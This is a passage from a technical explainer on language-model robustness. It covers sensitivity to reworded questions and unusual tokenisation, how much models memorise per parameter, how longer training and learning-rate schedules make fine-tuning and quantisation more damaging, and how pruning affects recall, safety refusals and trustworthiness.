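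Rewording a question can also make a model fail. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics questions altered in 13 ways, with about 100 questions for each type of alteration. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions and the researchers checked them. The table shows instability, the percentage of questions on which the alteration changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse.

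| Alteration | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Synonyms, idioms and similar substitutions | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Instability fell by more than half between 8 and 70 billion parameters, then stopped falling. With 100 questions, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so most of the differences between the two larger models could be due to chance. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size protects only against superficial changes. However, the models improved on substitutions and style about as much as on spelling, which suggests that the exception is narrower and limited to negation. Negation often changes the correct answer, so the model's answer often has to change too.

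Some of the improvement may also follow from higher accuracy. If a model gets 95% of both the original and the altered questions right, at most 10% of its answers can switch between right and wrong, while for a model that gets 80% right, up to 40% can. The instability score does not separate this effect from a real gain in robustness. In the same study, GPT-5, a later model, had an average instability of 1.6% on the mathematics questions but 8.8% on a test of following written instructions, where negation still changed the outcome 23% of the time.

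A model's input can also be altered without changing the text, by splitting words into different tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a given word the same way every time. It might always split "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", for example, although "rob", "ust" and "ness" spell the same word. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, replaced the usual splits with random ones in 27 languages and measured how much of its score each model lost.

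In the Qwen3 family, the relative loss on questions about a passage fell from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 12.0% at 8 billion and 10.8% at 14 billion. But the score with normal splits rose from 47.6 to 65.3 over the same range, so each model lost about 7 points. On mathematics problems, where the normal score stayed near 45, the loss shrank from 9.3 points to 7.3. The 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions on multiple-choice tests, so its results there are useless for comparison.

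Differences between model families were larger. Averaged over six tasks, Llama 3.1 lost 23.8% of its score and Qwen3 lost 11.4%. Both models had 8 billion parameters, so the number of weights doesn't explain why Llama was more sensitive to the splits.

### What larger models memorise

Larger language models memorise more of their training text. In 2022, Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted models with passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued the passages word for word (*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*). The amount of text the models reproduced grew log-linearly with model size, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same amount. It grew in the same way with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and with the length of the prompt.

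*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that even its largest model, which had 12 billion parameters, did not memorise most training sentences.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that the number of fully memorised sentences rose more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 12 billion, and takes this as a sign of limited capacity. The slowdown does not by itself show that the models were running out of capacity, because the first step is a 40-fold increase in size and the second only about fourfold. If the number rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, the first rise would be about 2.5 times as large as the second.

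Word-for-word copying is an imperfect measure, because a model that can add will give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits instead. If a model gives a passage probability p, a compression program can use the model to store the passage in about −log₂ p bits. They compared the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

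memorised bits = log₂(p under the trained model / p under the reference model), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150. The trained model has then memorised 50 bits of the passage. If both models predict the answer to a sum equally well, the measured memorisation is zero.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83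 bits per parameter.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which storage also grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter. The proportional growth is therefore better established than the exact figure.

Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that the models memorised individual passages until they approached their capacity. Once the training set held more information than the model could store, error on new text fell quickly. This is double descent again, with the amount of data varying instead of the number of weights. The researchers suggest that a model that cannot store every passage has to rely on what the passages have in common. A larger model needs more text to reach that point, so its extra capacity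 can worsen generalisation on a small, repeated dataset.

Current models are far past that point. One version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text.

Even so, the model could have memorised many passages completely, because it need not spread its storage evenly across the training text. If a 64-token passage takes 200 bits, 1% of the model's capacity could hold 1.4 million passages. These would make up only about 0.0006% of the training text and leave 99% of the capacity for general patterns. Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that a model is most likely to store passages that are repeated in its training text. Verbatim memorisation can therefore be a serious privacy problem even in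 a model that generalises well.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether they could use a passage's loss to tell if it was in the training set. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the test scored 96% when the training set had 19 million examples but only 55% when it had 171 million. Guessing would score 50%. With enough data, the typical training passage is no easier for the model to predict than a new one. Models trained on the largest sets, with duplicates removed, reproduced training passages about as often as unseen ones, so in those cases the copying reflected generalisation.

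### Longer training and more sensitive weights

Developers usually change a language model's weights after pretraining, by fine-tuning the model or by rounding its weights to save memory. Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile to these changes, even when the number of parameters stays the same.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instructions. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the one trained on 1.5 trillion. Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain the decline, because versions trained on more text always did better before fine-tuning.

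The decline did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Its size may have protected it, or it may not have trained for long enough. The smaller model's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger model had reached only about 430.

Springer and colleagues then trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The more text a model had trained on, the more the noise harmed its predictions. At first, further training improved the model more than it increased the damage, but eventually the damage grew faster. With stronger noise, this happened earlier in training. The same pattern appeared when the models were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate could limit the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

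They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But it also gives noise in the weights another route to the output, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ the standard deviation of the noise. The feature is worth learning only if

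σ > 2dγ²

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 reduces the error by 4 and adds 1 through noise, a net gain of 3. A feature of strength 0.2 reduces the error by only 0.04 and adds 0.1 through noise, so learning it makes the noisy network worse. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, and learning them improves the network as long as its weights are not disturbed.

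Another explanation is that developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a sharper minimum. The same change in a weight does more damage there. Suppose the loss in one direction is hw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. With learning rate η, each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w shrinks only if ηh is less than 2. Training therefore cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 200 at a rate of 0.01, or 2,000 at a rate of 0.001. A change of size u from the minimum raises the loss by hu²/2, the expression that Le Cun and colleagues used to choose which weights to prune.

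Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this is the main cause of the decline that Springer and colleagues found. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at several learning rates. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that language models train with noisy, adaptive steps, so the simple limit on curvature may not apply exactly.

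The same disagreement arises over quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits (four bits allow only 16 different values). *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantisation did more damage to models trained on more text, and that beyond some point extra text made the quantised model worse. For the same amount of text, however, quantisation damaged larger models less, and we would expect the opposite if surplus weights made a network fragile.

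In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute the role of training data. They followed six families of models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and measured the relative increase in loss after quantisation. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, this increase stayed fairly steady for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then grew sharply when the learning rate fell.

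To separate the two causes, the researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate at several points, up to 100 billion tokens. Quantisation damaged the resulting versions to a similar degree, even though they had been trained on very different amounts of data. When the researchers repeated the 2024 analysis with its original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate and a short final decay, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed level in the 160-million-parameter one.

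Springer and colleagues also lowered the learning rate gradually in their controlled experiments, so the schedule may explain some of their results. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging the weights from several training runs reduced the damage from rounding, in some cases to less than in any of the individual models. A model's tolerance for rounding therefore depends partly on training choices unrelated to its size.

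### Pruned language models

Pruning changes a language model more drastically than rounding does, and average scores may not show what has been lost. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin and colleagues tested recall of facts from the training text separately from the ability to use information in the prompt. Removing more than about 30% of the weights clearly reduced recall, but models could lose 60% to 70% and still use the prompt fairly well. Training a smaller model from the start had a similar effect. If storage is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, one would expect recall of facts to decline first. Weights that seem surplus on one test can be needed for another, as with the foggy photographs that Liebenwein and colleagues used in their experiments.

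The effect of pruning on safety also depends on how many weights are removed. Hasan and colleagues reported in *Pruning for Protection* (2024) that removing up to 20% of the weights, without retraining, made three chat models more likely to refuse harmful requests while preserving their scores on standard tests. The benefit was greater in models that were safer to begin with. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, privacy and robustness to altered inputs. Pruning half of the weights clearly harmed trustworthiness, while rounding them to 4 bits largely preserved the original behaviour. Rounding to 3 bits did much more damage than rounding to 4.

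Moderate pruning can improve one kind of robustness in a language model, as claim 5 predicts, but heavier pruning can reverse the gain. These thresholds come from models that developers have since replaced. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. With more training data, a model may store more information in each weight and so tolerate less pruning.
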